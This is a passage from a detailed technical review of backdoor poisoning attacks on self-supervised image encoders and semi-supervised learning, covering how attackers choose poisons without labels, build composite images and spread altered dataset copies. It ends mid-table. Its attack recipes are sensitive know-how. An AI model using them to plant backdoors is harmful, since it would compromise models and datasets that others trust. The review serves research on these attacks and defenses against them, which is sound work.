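However, the attacker could not have chosen Egyptian cat in advance. All ten categories had the same share of poisons, yet Egyptian cat received two and a half times as many false positives as tabby. The three categories with the most false positives are all house cats with striped or spotted coats, though the poisons also included cougars and tigers. Poisoning a group of related categories seems to link the trigger to the group, and which member receives the most false positives then depends on the classifier.

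The Rottweiler backdoor is also evidence that off-category poisons, which show something other than the target, can work. The other breeds among its most common wrong answers were Doberman, Staffordshire bullterrier, schipperke and EntleBucher. No Doberman picture in the collection carried the trigger, so every poison was off-category for an attacker who wanted the answer "Doberman", yet the poisons still produced that answer for some images. Saha and colleagues give no counts for the other breeds, so we can't say how much less often the attack succeeds when the poisons show the wrong breed.

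Part of the spread may be due to a weak classifier. It was trained on about 13 labeled pictures per category and classified only 30% of clean ImageNet-1k pictures correctly. Even with a clean encoder, it mistook 111 clean pictures for Rottweilers. A classifier that separated breeds better might have labeled more or fewer of the triggered pictures as Rottweilers.

### What counts as one category to an encoder

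Li and colleagues' formula for a poison's embedding helps explain why images of one kind of cat can replace images of another, while images from random categories can't. The term linking the trigger to the picture grows with t · c, the similarity between the trigger's embedding t and the clean picture's embedding c. Averaged over all the poisons, this is t · c̄, where c̄ is the average embedding of the clean pictures. Training therefore pulls the trigger's embedding toward c̄, and the pull is stronger when c̄ is longer.

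Suppose that a large set of poisons is spread evenly over k categories. Let two pictures of the same category have an average similarity of a, and two pictures of different categories an average similarity of b. If every embedding has length 1, then

$$|\bar{c}|^2 \approx \frac{a}{k} + \left(1-\frac{1}{k}\right)b$$

In an invented example with a = 0.6, the average of poisons from one category has length 0.77. If the poisons come from ten kinds of cat, with a similarity between categories of b = 0.4, the length is 0.65, so the set keeps 84% of the pull. If they come from 100 unrelated categories, with b = 0, the length is 0.08, and the set keeps a tenth of the pull. Most of the difference comes from b.

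The example also suggests why the effect spreads to other dogs. If dog breeds are as similar to each other as the cats in the example, a trigger exactly at the Rottweilers' average has a similarity of 0.77 to a typical Rottweiler, 0.52 to a typical dog of another breed, and zero to a laptop. The other content of a test picture containing the trigger can then easily make the picture more similar to a neighboring breed than to Rottweilers.

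An encoder trained without labels has no list of categories, only embeddings that are more or less similar. The person who later trains the classifier decides whether an Egyptian cat and a tabby belong to different categories. The ten-cat poisons are therefore a single-category set if that person uses one label for all cats, and a mixed set if the labels are individual breeds. The attacker needs pictures that the encoder places close together, in a region that the later classifier will give the desired label.

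### When the model guesses the labels

Semi-supervised learning is a useful comparison because its training involves categories, even though most of the pictures have no labels. The developer supplies a few labeled pictures, and the model predicts labels for the rest. In FixMatch, a common method, the model classifies a lightly distorted version of each unlabeled picture. If its confidence is above a threshold, the answer becomes a "pseudo-label", and the model is trained to give the same answer for a heavily distorted version.

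In *The Perils of Learning From Unlabeled Data*, Shejwalkar, Lyu and Houmansadr (2023) describe an attack that poisons only unlabeled pictures of the target category. On CIFAR-10, they put a faint grid on 100 pictures, or 2% of one category. The attack succeeded 84–97% of the time against four semi-supervised methods, and 82% of the time against a fifth with only half as many poisons. They think the model first gives a poisoned picture of a horse, for example, the pseudo-label "horse" because it recognizes the horse. As it keeps training on that label, it learns that the grid is an easier clue. If the poisons showed several categories, their pseudo-labels would differ and the model would learn to ignore the grid.

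Shejwalkar and colleagues' evidence that poisons should come from the target category is weaker than their explanation. They tested DeHiB, an older attack that perturbs pictures from both the target and other categories and is meant to make the model classify them all as the target. With 100 poisons on CIFAR-10, it succeeded about 1% of the time, or 11–36% if the attacker had the victim's labeled pictures. Random cropping spoils the perturbation. In one set of examples, an altered airplane, car and bird were all classified as horses before cropping, but as a ship and two cats afterward. However, three other attacks in the same comparison used only target-category pictures and never did better than about 10%, so DeHiB's choice of categories alone can't explain its failure. Shejwalkar and colleagues also report that simple triggers on pictures of other categories "completely fail", but they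 give no figures.

Connor and Emanuele (2022) tested mixing more closely in *Rethinking Backdoor Data Poisoning Attacks in the Context of Semi-Supervised Learning*. They attacked FixMatch on CIFAR-10 with 500 poisons, each a blend of one target-category picture and one picture from another category chosen at random, with a trigger in all four corners. When the other picture made up 20% of the blend, the attack worked well on average but poorly for some targets, including automobiles and ships. At 40% it worked well for every target they tried, and at 60% it failed.

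The attack seems to work better when the pictures are somewhat hard for the model to classify, because the model then relies more on the trigger. If the pictures are too hard to classify, the model gives the poisons pseudo-labels from many categories. In supervised training, where poisons keep a fixed label, Connor and Emanuele found no such limit for adversarial perturbations. The more they disguised the pictures, the better the attack worked.

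Connor and Emanuele then combined easy and confusing poisons in one set. Replacing 50 of 500 plain automobile pictures with blends that were 55% something else made the attack much stronger. In another version, all 500 were automobile pictures with adversarial perturbations of different strengths. Making 25 of the perturbations very strong helped slightly, but making 125 very strong made the attack fail. So a set drawn entirely from the target category can fail if the model treats enough of the pictures as something else. They suggest that unaltered pictures from other categories could serve as the confusing part, but they didn't test this.

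The model's guesses can also change in the attacker's favor. Connor and Emanuele tracked the pseudo-labels during successful attacks and saw a tipping point, after which nearly all the poisons took the target label, including some that the model had confidently placed in other categories. This can't happen in crop-matching, because an encoder never assigns a poison to a category, so a majority of goose pictures can't cause the occasional laptop picture to be relabeled. However, semi-supervised training would treat Egyptian cats and tabbies as different categories if the labels separated them, whereas an encoder may treat them as nearly the same. The rule that poisons must come from one category is therefore stricter in semi-supervised learning than in encoder training.

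### Few newer tests

Very few studies directly test mixed-category poisons on encoders, and none from 2025 or 2026 seems to repeat the random or ten-cat experiment. Dai and colleagues selected six image-only attacks for their 2026 evaluation, and the methods they describe all rely on target-category pictures, objects cut from them, or the target's position in the embedding space. *ESTAS (2022)* reports more than 99% success with a single target-category picture, but its attacker controls the encoder's training, which a poisoner can't do.

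Zhou, Zhuo and colleagues (2026) made the nearest recent comparison in *Hidden Backdoor Attack on Deep Contrastive Clustering*. They attacked a network that learns embeddings by matching crops and sorts pictures into groups at the same time. On ImageNet-10, which has 13,000 pictures in ten categories, they compared poisoning one category with poisoning several. They measured accuracy as the share of pictures that land in the right group once each group has been matched to a category. Accuracy fell from 89.3% on clean pictures to 80.5% on triggered ones with poisons from one category, and from 88.4% to 73.3% with poisons from several.

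That result is weak evidence for mixing, because each category had its own trigger and the test pictures carried triggers belonging to other categories. The experiment therefore amounts to several single-category attacks at once, and it measures lost accuracy rather than how often the model gives the attacker's chosen answer. It is also uncertain whether poisoning several categories lowers accuracy more than poisoning one. When Zhou and colleagues tried three patches on a single category, accuracy on triggered pictures ranged from 83.1% down to 73.2%, so the most damaging patch lowered accuracy as much as the poisons from several categories did.

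## Choosing poisons from a dataset without labels

Poisoned images from mixed categories work so poorly that an attacker seems to need someone who can tell the categories apart. In Wang and colleagues' paper, an attacker without labels instead uses a clean encoder to find images that probably belong to the same category.

### An altered copy of a public dataset

CEM500K, a public collection of 500,000 electron microscope images of cells, is one example of a dataset that an attacker could poison. Large datasets can be slow to download and some require permission, so people share unofficial copies. An attacker can obtain the clean dataset, add a trigger to a small number of images and offer the altered copy for download.

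Studies of public datasets suggest that unofficial copies are common. By May 2024, Jiménez-Sánchez, Avlona and colleagues (2024), in *Copycats*, had counted 640 copies of one 38 GB medical image dataset, totaling 2.35 TB. The average copy is therefore about a tenth the size of the original, so most must be partial or compressed, and users are unlikely to expect an exact match. Kirchhoff, Roy and colleagues (2026), in *Dataset Collections*, compared 565,000 3D scans from 1,034 public datasets and found at least 118,000 duplicate pairs. *DIPBox* (2026) reports that some brain tumor datasets on the sharing site Hugging Face appeared to consist of images from earlier uploads, although their descriptions mentioned no source dataset.

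Copies of a dataset can also remain available after its makers withdraw it. Peng, Mathur and Narayanan (2021), in *Mitigating Dataset Harms Requires Stewardship*, followed two collections of photographs of people that their makers withdrew in April 2019. One, MS-Celeb-1M, remained available through Academic Torrents and Archive.org, and researchers were still publishing papers based on both in 2020. Someone who downloads a withdrawn dataset may have no official version to compare it with.

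These studies looked for duplicates and missing records, not triggers, so they can't show whether poisoned copies are in circulation. A checksum from the dataset's maker would expose any alteration, but only to users who check it. Kirchhoff and colleagues have put image fingerprints online for comparison but designed the matching to tolerate small differences, so a picture with a small patch would probably still match its original. A user could learn that a dataset is a copy but not that someone had altered it.

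### Taking the smallest cluster that fills the budget

Wang and colleagues propose two ways to choose the poisons, and both start by running the dataset through a clean encoder, which the attacker can download or train. In their published code, the attacker trains the encoder on the victim's own pretraining collection, which someone who holds the whole dataset can do.

Their simpler method groups the embeddings with K-means, a standard clustering algorithm. K-means starts with K centers, assigns each picture to the nearest one, moves each center to the average of its group, and repeats until the groups stop changing. The attacker then takes the smallest cluster with at least M pictures, where M is the poison budget, and adds the trigger to M of them, chosen at random.

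Small clusters are better because K-means divides the pictures unevenly. In the CIFAR-10 experiments, every category had 4,500 pictures in the pretraining collection, but the clusters ranged from 2,000 pictures to more than 10,000. So at most 45% of the pictures in a cluster of 10,000 could belong to one category. Wang and colleagues found that the class consistency rate, the fraction of a poison set that belongs to its most common category, was generally higher in smaller clusters.

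The result depends on where the cluster centers start. With ten clusters, the average consistency on CIFAR-10 was 82%, but a bad start could lower it to about 20%, not much better than the 10% expected from random choice. An attacker without labels can't measure consistency and so can't easily tell a bad run from a good one.

The attacker may not know how many categories to look for either. Wang and colleagues tried the silhouette score, which measures how well separated the clusters are and needs no labels. The score was highest for 11 clusters, which worked as well as the true number, ten. With 5 and 20 clusters, average consistency fell to 74% and 70% respectively. The silhouette score barely distinguished 11 clusters from ten (0.0835 against 0.0821, on a scale from −1 to 1), so it may be a poor guide to the number of categories in a dataset where they are less obvious.

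### Taking the group that stands apart

K-means divides up the whole dataset, although the attacker needs only one good group. The other method, contrastive selection, looks for that group directly. Wang and colleagues derive it from mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces the uncertainty about another. Let X be a picture drawn at random from the dataset, Z its embedding, and S a yes-or-no variable that records whether the picture carries the trigger. Self-supervised training tries to make Z hold as much information about X as possible. The encoder should therefore learn S most readily if S accounts for a large part of that information, which suggests choosing the poisons that maximize

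$$I(X;Z;S) = I(X;Z) - I(X;Z \mid S)$$

The first term on the right is the information that the embedding holds about the picture. The second is what it adds for someone who already knows whether the picture is a poison. If the encoder is good enough to keep nearly everything, the first term is about H(X), the total uncertainty about which picture came up, and the second is about H(X|S), the uncertainty that remains within the poisoned and unpoisoned groups. This leaves

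$$I(X;S) = H(X) - H(X \mid S)$$

Programs that build decision trees use the same quantity, called information gain, to choose how to split the data next. It seems to be higher when a split leaves little variety within each group.

Taken literally, the formula gives the same value to all poison sets of a given size, so it can't be used alone to choose among them. This is because it treats any two pictures as simply different, whether or not they look alike. For example, suppose there are three goose pictures and three laptop pictures, with a budget of two poisons. The uncertainty about which of the six was drawn is log₂ 6, or 2.58 bits. If the poisons are two geese, 1 bit remains within the poisoned pair and 2 bits within the other four, a weighted average of 1.67 bits, so the gain is 0.92 bits. The gain is the same if the poisons are a goose and a laptop.

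The choice of which pictures to poison matters once we ask about categories instead of individual pictures. Whether a picture shows a goose or a laptop is 1 bit of information. S provides 0.46 bits of that if the attacker poisons two geese, but none if the attacker poisons one goose and one laptop. Wang and colleagues point out that this explains why attackers with labels poison a single category. Attackers without labels need a substitute for the category, and they can use the similarities between embeddings.

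The method therefore replaces the mutual information with a measure built like SimCLR's training loss, which is high when the poisons are similar to one another and unlike everything else. Checking every possible set of M pictures would take far too long, so the program only considers sets made up of one picture and its nearest neighbors. For each picture x, it ranks the whole dataset by similarity to x, starting with x itself, and calculates

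$$\text{score}(x) = \sum_{j=1}^{M} s_j - \sum_{j=M+1}^{2M} s_j$$

where sⱼ is the similarity between x and the picture in place j of the ranking. The attacker puts the trigger on the M pictures closest to whichever picture has the highest score. The next table shows the calculation with invented similarities and a budget of three.

| Starting picture | Three most similar pictures | Next three | Score |
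|---|---|---|---|
| Goose | 1.0, 0.9, 0.8 | 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 | 2.1 |
| Tabby cat | 1.0, 0.95, 0.95 | 0.9, 0.9, 0.85 | 0.25 |
| Unusual teapot | 1.0, 0.3, 0.2 | 0.2, 0.1, 0.1 | 1.1 |

The goose is selected because its group has about as many images as the budget allows, with a gap before the next closest image. The tabby has the closest neighbors, but so many similar cats surround it that adding a trigger to three of them would leave others that look almost the same without one. The teapot is far from the other images and has no group around it.

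Contrastive selection has no random start, so it always selects the same poisons from the same embeddings. Once an encoder is available, either method takes about ten seconds on one graphics card.

### Success with and without labels

Wang and colleagues trained encoders on 90% of each collection and linear classifiers on the labeled remainder. They poisoned 0.6% of the ImageNet-100 pretraining images (about 700) and 6% of the CIFAR-10 ones (2,700), using a small patch as the trigger. Since the attacker has no target category in mind, they treated the category to which the classifier assigned the most triggered images as the target. The table shows the attack success rate in percent.

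| Encoder's training method | ImageNet-100: random | ImageNet-100: clustering | ImageNet-100: contrastive | CIFAR-10: random | CIFAR-10: clustering | CIFAR-10: contrastive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimCLR | 1.2 | 40.3 | 74.5 | 14.9 | 98.8 | 88.2 |
| MoCo v2 | 0.9 | 12.3 | 50.4 | 9.0 | 44.0 | 62.1 |
| BYOL | 6.5 | 23.7 | 72.4 | 6.1 | 47.9 | 41.4 |
| Barlow Twins | 0.9 | 19.8 | 73.9 | 12.2 | 19.7 | 44.3 |
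| DINO | – | 21.4 | 55.0 | – | – | – |
| MoCo v3 | – | 36.8 | 69.8 | – | – | – |

Choosing poisons at random performed close to chance in most runs, consistent with Saha and colleagues' experience with random poisons. Contrastive selection did far better than clustering on ImageNet-100 with every training method, but on CIFAR-10 contrastive selection and clustering each did better twice.

To see how much labels would have helped, Wang and colleagues used them to draw all the poisons from the most common category in each selection. On ImageNet-100 with SimCLR, this raised success from 40.3% to 53.5% for the category found by clustering, and from 74.5% to 75.0% for the one found by contrastive selection. Contrastive selection therefore lost almost nothing by working without labels. It lost more on CIFAR-10, where success was 88.2% without labels and 95.3% with them, so the paper's general claim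 that the gap for SimCLR is less than one point does not hold there.

The comparison also shows that clustering did worse on ImageNet-100 partly because of the category it selected. Contrastive selection beat clustering by 34 points, and 21 points of that gap remain when both attackers have perfect labels. Contrastive selection may have found an easier category by luck. But it looks for a group that stands apart from the rest, and the trigger may be easier to attach to such a group.

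In all these runs, the encoder stayed frozen after pretraining. Fine-tuning, which retrains the whole network on the labeled pictures, weakened the backdoors much more on ImageNet-100 than on CIFAR-10. On ImageNet-100, the success rate fell from 74.5% to 24.6% for contrastive selection and from 40.3% to 4.2% for clustering. On CIFAR-10, the rates after fine-tuning were still 70.4% and 83.2%, respectively. Poisons chosen with labels did no better than contrastive selection after fine-tuning, succeeding 19.5% of the time on ImageNet-100 and 67.6% on CIFAR-10.

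PatchSearch, a defense by Tejankar and colleagues, removes suspicious images from the pretraining collection. On ImageNet-100, it cut the attack success rate to 2.4% for each of the two no-label methods and to 1.7% for poisons chosen with labels. Wang and colleagues conclude that no-label backdoors resist this defense better, but all three rates are so close to the chance rate of 1% that the difference means little.

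Wang and colleagues presented these results as a workshop poster, according to the conference's page for their paper, and nobody seems to have repeated them independently. Dai and colleagues reran six attacks in 2026, but not this one.

### How consistent the poisons have to be

Wang and colleagues also tried each half of the contrastive score alone, choosing poisons only for their similarity to one another or only for their distance from the rest. They repeated both main methods on CIFAR-10 with embeddings from other kinds of encoder. These runs let us compare class consistency and success. All figures in the next table are for victims trained with SimCLR.

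| Collection | How the attacker chose the poisons | Class consistency rate | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-100 | Random | 1.7% | 1.2% |
| ImageNet-100 | Similarity to one another only | 38.8% | 1.8% |
| ImageNet-100 | Distance from the rest only | 44.4% | 3.3% |
| ImageNet-100 | Clustering | 94.3% | 40.3% |
| ImageNet-100 | Contrastive | 99.7% | 74.5% |
| ImageNet-100 | Known labels, two categories | 100% | 53.5%, 75.0% |
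| CIFAR-10 | Random | 10.7% | 14.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | Distance from the rest only | 62.7% | 39.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | Contrastive, using a Barlow Twins encoder | 65.4% | 59.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | Nine other selections | 83–98% | 82–99% |
| CIFAR-10 | Known labels, two categories | 100% | 95.3%, 99.6% |

Sets with low consistency did badly and sets with high consistency did well, but the table doesn't show where the threshold is. On ImageNet-100, no selection had a consistency between 44% and 94%. On CIFAR-10, sets in which more than a third of the poisons showed something other than the target category still produced a substantial backdoor.

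On CIFAR-10, raising consistency above about 83% brought no visible benefit. The most consistent of the nine selections, at 98%, had the lowest success rate, 82%, while a set with 87% consistency reached 99%. Consistency also doesn't determine success across training methods, since the 87% set, which clustering chose for the main experiment, had success rates from 20% to 99% depending on how the victim trained the encoder.

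The selections differ in more than consistency, most obviously in their main category. In the runs with known labels, changing the category sometimes shifted success by more than 20 points, even though every poison belonged to the chosen category.

A less obvious difference is the number of poisons in the main category. At 39% and 44% consistency, the ImageNet-100 sets contained only about 270 and 310 pictures of it. Saha and colleagues' success rate fell by more than two thirds when they went from 1,300 poisons to 650, though neither set had off-category pictures. The weak ImageNet-100 results may therefore reflect too few poisons of one category, with the others merely taking up places in the set. The CIFAR-10 sets with 63–65% consistency still had about 1,700 pictures of their main category. The paper doesn't test whether off-category poisons do active harm, which one could do by comparing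 the results of 300 poisons from one category with and without 400 others.

The encoder may also represent images with different labels similarly. Saha and colleagues' set of ten kinds of cat has a class consistency rate of only 10%, but it worked because the encoder represented the cats similarly. Wang and colleagues don't report which other categories were in their inconsistent sets, so we can't tell whether those sets were mixtures of related categories.

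### What the attacker still needs

Contrastive selection removes the need to name categories, but the attacker must still see every picture in the dataset and be able to alter any of them. The budget is also large. In the main experiments it equals 60% of one category's pictures on both collections, slightly more than the 50% in Saha and colleagues' main attack. With SimCLR on CIFAR-10, both methods stayed above 50% success when the poison rate was lowered to 2%, or 900 pictures, which is a fifth of a category. The paper has no results for smaller budgets on ImageNet-100.

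The attacker also has to accept whatever category the selection yields. Except with random poisons, the category most often assigned to triggered images was always the most common one in the poison set, so an attacker can predict the trigger's effect by looking at the selected images. An attacker who can't interpret electron microscope images, however, might not be able to name the category.

Contrastive selection scores every picture as a possible starting point and keeps the best one, so the attacker doesn't choose the target category. An attacker with one picture of the desired category could instead start from that picture and poison its nearest neighbors. The poisoned set would probably be less consistent, because the program could no longer pick the clearest group in the dataset. Wang and colleagues didn't test this.

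### Using the method on a private collection

Someone who can only post pictures online could run the same selection on their own collection. For example, a person with 20,000 unsorted microscope images could download an encoder, find several hundred images with similar embeddings, add the trigger to them and post them. The procedure doesn't require the pictures to come from the victim's dataset, but nobody seems to have tested it this way, and there are reasons to expect weaker results.

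The score would measure only whether a group stands apart from the rest of the attacker's own pictures. Geese are easy to separate from laptops and ambulances, but the victim's collection may contain many ducks and swans. A private collection may also be too small to contain several hundred pictures of one thing.

Poisons posted online would also add to the category's clean pictures instead of replacing them, so 700 poisons would make up 37% of the category on ImageNet-100 instead of 60%. A filter that removes near-duplicates could also be a problem, because the method picks pictures that resemble one another.

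For everyday objects, the attacker could search the web by name, though selection might still help remove stray results. *Wicked Oddities* (2024) describes a related attack on supervised training, in which the attacker has pictures from only one category and uses a pretrained model to choose which to poison. The attacker picks those that are hard to classify, so that the victim's model relies on the trigger. Contrastive selection instead picks a tight group that the encoder already separates well. Selection rules from supervised attacks may therefore be a poor guide for poisoning an encoder.

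### Category knowledge in a newer attack

The clustering attack that Zhou and colleagues published in October 2026 is also meant to work without labels. Their algorithm draws subsets of the training pictures and gives each subset its own trigger. But their experiments assigned triggers by category in both training and testing, which requires knowledge the attacker isn't supposed to have.

Zhou and colleagues say they use the categories only to define the poisoned subsets and measure the scope of the attack, and that the victim's training needs no labels. But the attacker has to define those subsets. Without labels, an attacker who followed the algorithm as written would scatter each trigger across random categories, much like the random choice that failed in Wang and colleagues' tests.

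The poisoning budgets are also large, at 5–20% of the training set. Zhou and colleagues tested different triggers on a single category at a poison rate of 10%. ImageNet-10 has ten equal categories, so by their definition of the rate, they poisoned every image in that category. K-means clusters could replace the known categories, with a separate trigger for each cluster, but they did not try this.

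## Pasting a few target-category images into other pictures

The attacks described so far put the trigger on hundreds of different pictures of one category. An attacker with only a few such pictures can paste each one into many other images and place the trigger beside it. PoisonedEncoder, CorruptEncoder and Noisy Alignment, published between 2022 and 2025, all use composite images of this kind.

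### Two crops with nothing else in common

A composite might show a goose on the left and a trigger on the right. When the training program takes two random crops from it, sometimes one contains only the goose and the other only the trigger. Because the encoder has to give any two crops of the same picture similar embeddings, it learns to place the trigger near geese.

Saha and colleagues' one-sided control failed because both views showed the dog. Li and colleagues' formula shows what changes when they don't. Let one crop show the trigger on some background, with embeddings t and b, and let the other show the target object, with embedding c′. If the trigger has a share w of the first embedding, the similarity that training tries to raise is

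$$(1-w)\,b \cdot c' + w\,t \cdot c'$$

For a poisoned image, the first term compares a goose with, for example, a kitchen containing the trigger, rather than two views of the same dog. The background changes from one poisoned image to the next, so the trigger is the only thing that all the trigger crops share. The easiest way for the model to raise the similarity is therefore to respond strongly to the trigger and move its representation toward that of geese.

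Chen and colleagues tested such pairs directly in their paper on Noisy Alignment. They took control of the training program and added pairs, each with an off-category picture containing the trigger and a clean picture of the target category. On ImageNet-100, the attack success rate was 96–99% with all four training methods they tried. A poisoner can't choose the training pairs, but can design pictures whose random crops will sometimes produce such pairs.

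### PoisonedEncoder: one chosen photo at a time

*PoisonedEncoder* (Liu, Jia and Gong, 2022) mainly describes an attack without a trigger. The attacker picks a particular photo, such as one of a stop sign, and wants later classifiers to mislabel it, for example as "speed limit". To make a poisoned image, the attacker joins this photo to a reference image from the target category. The two can go side by side or one above the other, in either order, which gives four layouts.

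In the main experiments, the attacker had one photo and 50 reference images. The poisons made up 1% of the pretraining collection, or 500 composites for CIFAR-10 and 1,000 for Tiny-ImageNet. Liu and colleagues ran each test ten times with random photos and target categories, so a success rate of 0.8 means the attack worked on eight photos out of ten.

| Downstream task | Encoder trained on CIFAR-10 | Encoder trained on Tiny-ImageNet |
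|---|---|---|
| STL-10 (animals and vehicles) | 8 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| Face masks (worn or not) | 9 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| EuroSAT (satellite pictures) | 5 of 10 | 4 of 10 |

They also measured how close the encoder placed the chosen photo to the reference images. With CIFAR-10 and STL-10, the average similarity was 0.18 for a clean encoder and 0.69 for a poisoned one. An older method, which Liu and colleagues adapted from semi-supervised learning, blends the two pictures instead of joining them. It reached an average similarity of 0.46 and succeeded on five photos.

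The attack can still fail after the encoder has learned the association. In another test, on STL-10, it worked on all nine photos tried for most target categories, but on only five for "monkey" and one for "dog". The downstream classifier was also unusually bad at these two categories and recognized only about half of the ordinary monkeys and dogs. Getting the encoder to represent a photo similarly to pictures of dogs helps the attack little if the classifier doesn't recognize those pictures as dogs.

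Liu and colleagues turned the method into a backdoor by replacing the single photo with 500 off-category pictures, each with a 10 × 10 pixel patch. They combined these with 50 pictures of airplanes to make 500 poisoned images for CIFAR-10, which already has an airplane category. On average over ten runs, the STL-10 classifier labeled 96.5% of patched test pictures as airplanes. That is a strong result for so few reference images, but they tried no other target, and the patch covered about a tenth of each 32 × 32 test picture.

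### CorruptEncoder: 650 poisons from three objects

CorruptEncoder, by Zhang and colleagues, uses only three reference images. They argue that with so few, joining whole pictures, as PoisonedEncoder does, repeats the same backgrounds too often. If the three dogs stand on lawns, those lawns appear in hundreds of poisoned images, and the encoder may associate the trigger with grass. They therefore cut out each dog along a hand-traced outline and pasted it into photographs of unrelated places. They placed the trigger, a 40 × 40 patch of random colors, away from the dog and made 650 poisoned images, a poisoning rate of 0.5%.

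They trained the encoders with MoCo v2 on ImageNet100-A, a random selection of 100 ImageNet categories. One downstream task used the same 100 categories, and another, ImageNet100-B, used 100 different ones. The other two tasks were identifying cat and dog breeds (Pets) and kinds of flowers (Flowers). The table gives attack success rates in percent, averaged over three runs, with the number of reference images in brackets.

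| Downstream task | Target category | Clean encoder | SSL-Backdoor (650) | CTRL (650) | PoisonedEncoder (3) | CorruptEncoder (3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet100-A | Greater Swiss Mountain dog | 0.4 | 5.5 | 28.8 | 76.7 | 96.2 |
| ImageNet100-B | African hunting dog | 0.4 | 14.3 | 20.5 | 53.2 | 89.9 |
| Pets | Havanese | 1.5 | 4.6 | 35.4 | 45.8 | 72.1 |
| Flowers | lotus | 0 | 1 | 18 | 44.4 | 89 |

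CorruptEncoder did best on all four tasks, although Dai and colleagues later found that both it and PoisonedEncoder performed at chance level on CIFAR-10. The poisoned encoders were about as accurate on clean pictures as the clean encoder. The comparison with SSL-Backdoor and CTRL on Pets and Flowers is less even than it looks, because those collections may not contain 650 pictures of one category, and Zhang and colleagues used duplicates to make up any shortfall.

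CorruptEncoder succeeded 84–99% of the time with each of three other targets from ImageNet100-B. For one of them, the Rottweiler, it reached 90.6% and PoisonedEncoder only 7.3% with the same reference images, which gives some support to the argument for cutting out the object. But the two attacks also place the trigger differently, so the lawns may not explain the whole gap.

The choice of pretraining collection seemed to matter little. Zhang and colleagues replaced ImageNet100-A with either SUN397, which contains photographs of places, or MSCOCO, which shows everyday scenes with several objects. The attack's success rate on ImageNet100-B was at least 93% in both cases.

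### Why the layout matters

Most pairs of random crops from a composite are useless to the attacker, because one crop catches both the object and the trigger, or neither, or because both catch the same thing. Zhang and colleagues looked for the layout with the most useful pairs. They assume that both crops are squares with the same side length s, and that every length up to the shorter side of the picture, S, is equally likely. The probability that the first crop shows only the object and the second shows the trigger without the object is then

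$$p = \frac{1}{S}\int_0^S p_1(s)\,p_2(s)\,ds$$

Here p₁ is the chance that a crop of side s lies entirely inside the object, and p₂ is the chance that it contains the whole trigger and no part of the object. Each can be found by comparing areas. The position of the crop's upper left corner fixes the crop, so the chance is the area of suitable corner positions divided by the area of all possible ones. For an object of width o_w and height o_h in a picture of width b_w and height b_h,

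$$p_1(s) = \frac{(o_w-s)(o_h-s)}{(b_w-s)(b_h-s)}$$

In an invented example, a square object with 200-pixel sides fills the left half of a picture 400 pixels wide and 200 high, and a 40-pixel trigger is in the center of the right half. For crops with 100-pixel sides, p₁ is (100 × 100)/(300 × 100), or one third. The crop can move within a range of 60 pixels horizontally and 60 vertically while still containing the whole trigger, so p₂ is (60 × 60)/(300 × 100), or 12%. The chance of a useful pair is therefore 4%. If the trigger were in the far corner of the picture, only one crop position would contain all of it, and the chance would be practically zero.

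Averaged over all crop sizes, the chance in this example is 2.2%. It falls to 0.3% if the picture is 300 pixels wide, because few crops then fit beside the object. It also falls, to 1.2%, at 600 pixels, where many crops land on empty background.

Zhang and colleagues prove that the object should be at the edge of the picture, which leaves the most room for crops that avoid it. The trigger should be in the center of the remaining area, and the picture should be no taller than the object when the two are side by side. They found numerically that the best width is about twice the object's, and the attack also succeeded most often at that width in their experiments.

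Even with the best layout, few pairs of crops are useful. Either of the two crops can be the one with the trigger, which doubles the chance in the example to about 4.5%. Over 200 passes through the collection, the number used in the main experiments, 650 such poisons would provide about 5,800 useful pairs. This is only a rough figure, because real training programs also use rectangular crops and leave out very small ones. The low rate may explain why the attacker still inserts hundreds of composites after collecting only three objects.

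### Making sure the classifier recognizes the objects

CorruptEncoder has the same weakness as PoisonedEncoder. It moves the trigger toward three particular dogs, so it depends on the downstream classifier recognizing at least some of them. Zhang and colleagues found that the attack succeeded more often as they went from one to four reference images, which they attribute to a greater chance that the classifier recognizes at least some of the reference objects. They also warn that the attack may fail if the few reference objects mostly have features that other categories share.

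The trigger can make this problem worse. When training pulls the trigger and a dog together, the dog may move as well and end up away from the rest of its breed. An improved version, CorruptEncoder+, tries to hold it in place. The attacker collects a few more pictures of the target category, called support images, and makes some of the poisons by joining a reference image to a support image, without a trigger. The aim is to maximize

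$$\mathrm{sim}(f_o, f_e) + \lambda\,\mathrm{sim}(f_o, f_{cls})$$

where f_o is the embedding of the reference object, f_e that of the trigger, and f_cls the center of the target category. The attacker can't change the training loss, so λ only stands for the mix of poisons. For every poison with a trigger, there are λ support poisons.

In the standard version, λ is 1/4, so 130 of the 650 poisons are support poisons. With five support images, success rose from 72.1% to 93.6% on Pets and from 89.9% to 97.8% on ImageNet100-B. On Pets, one support image raised it to 79.7% and ten raised it to 97.9%. The attacker therefore needs eight target-category pictures for the standard version instead of three.

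The attack on Pets still succeeded 88.4% of the time when 390 of the 650 poisons were support poisons. Only the other 260 carried the trigger, 40% as many as in the original attack, which succeeded less often. A large part of the original attack's failures on Pets therefore probably came from the position of the reference objects, not a shortage of triggers.

### Noisy Alignment: teaching the encoder to ignore the rest

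At test time, the trigger appears on pictures outside the target category. If it is on a picture of a panda, both the trigger and the panda affect the encoder's output, and the panda may affect it more. Noisy Alignment tries to prevent this by also putting the trigger on pictures of other things during training. Chen and colleagues call these pictures "shadow images". They paste the trigger in the center of each shadow image and place that image directly beside a reference image of the same size. PoisonedEncoder's backdoor version combines the same two kinds of picture, so the newer Noisy Alignment paper mainly contributes its analysis and its choice of layout.

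The analysis splits the embedding of a shadow image with a trigger, v, into two parts. If u is the embedding of a reference image, scaled to length 1, then α = v · u measures how far v extends in the reference image's direction. The rest, v⊥, is at right angles to u and holds whatever the encoder has recorded about the panda. The similarity between the two pictures is

$$\cos(v,u) = \frac{\alpha}{\sqrt{\alpha^2 + \lVert v_\perp \rVert^2}}$$

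Training can raise the similarity by increasing α, which the paper calls alignment, or by shrinking v⊥, which it calls compression. For example, if α is 0.5 and v⊥ has length 0.87, the similarity is 0.5. Halving v⊥ raises it to 0.76 without changing α. Chen and colleagues think earlier attacks do poorly because they provide only alignment.

The two terms affect cosine similarity only through the ratio of α to the length of v⊥, so doubling α has exactly the same effect as halving v⊥. It is more useful to distinguish between the poisons themselves. Poisons that show the trigger beside many different objects train the encoder to ignore those objects.

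On ImageNet-100, Chen and colleagues inserted about 650 poisons and compared the success rates of several attacks at the end of training. The table gives these rates in percent, and its last column shows the test in which they controlled the pairs.

| Training method | SSL-Backdoor | CorruptEncoder+ | Noisy Alignment | Controlled pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
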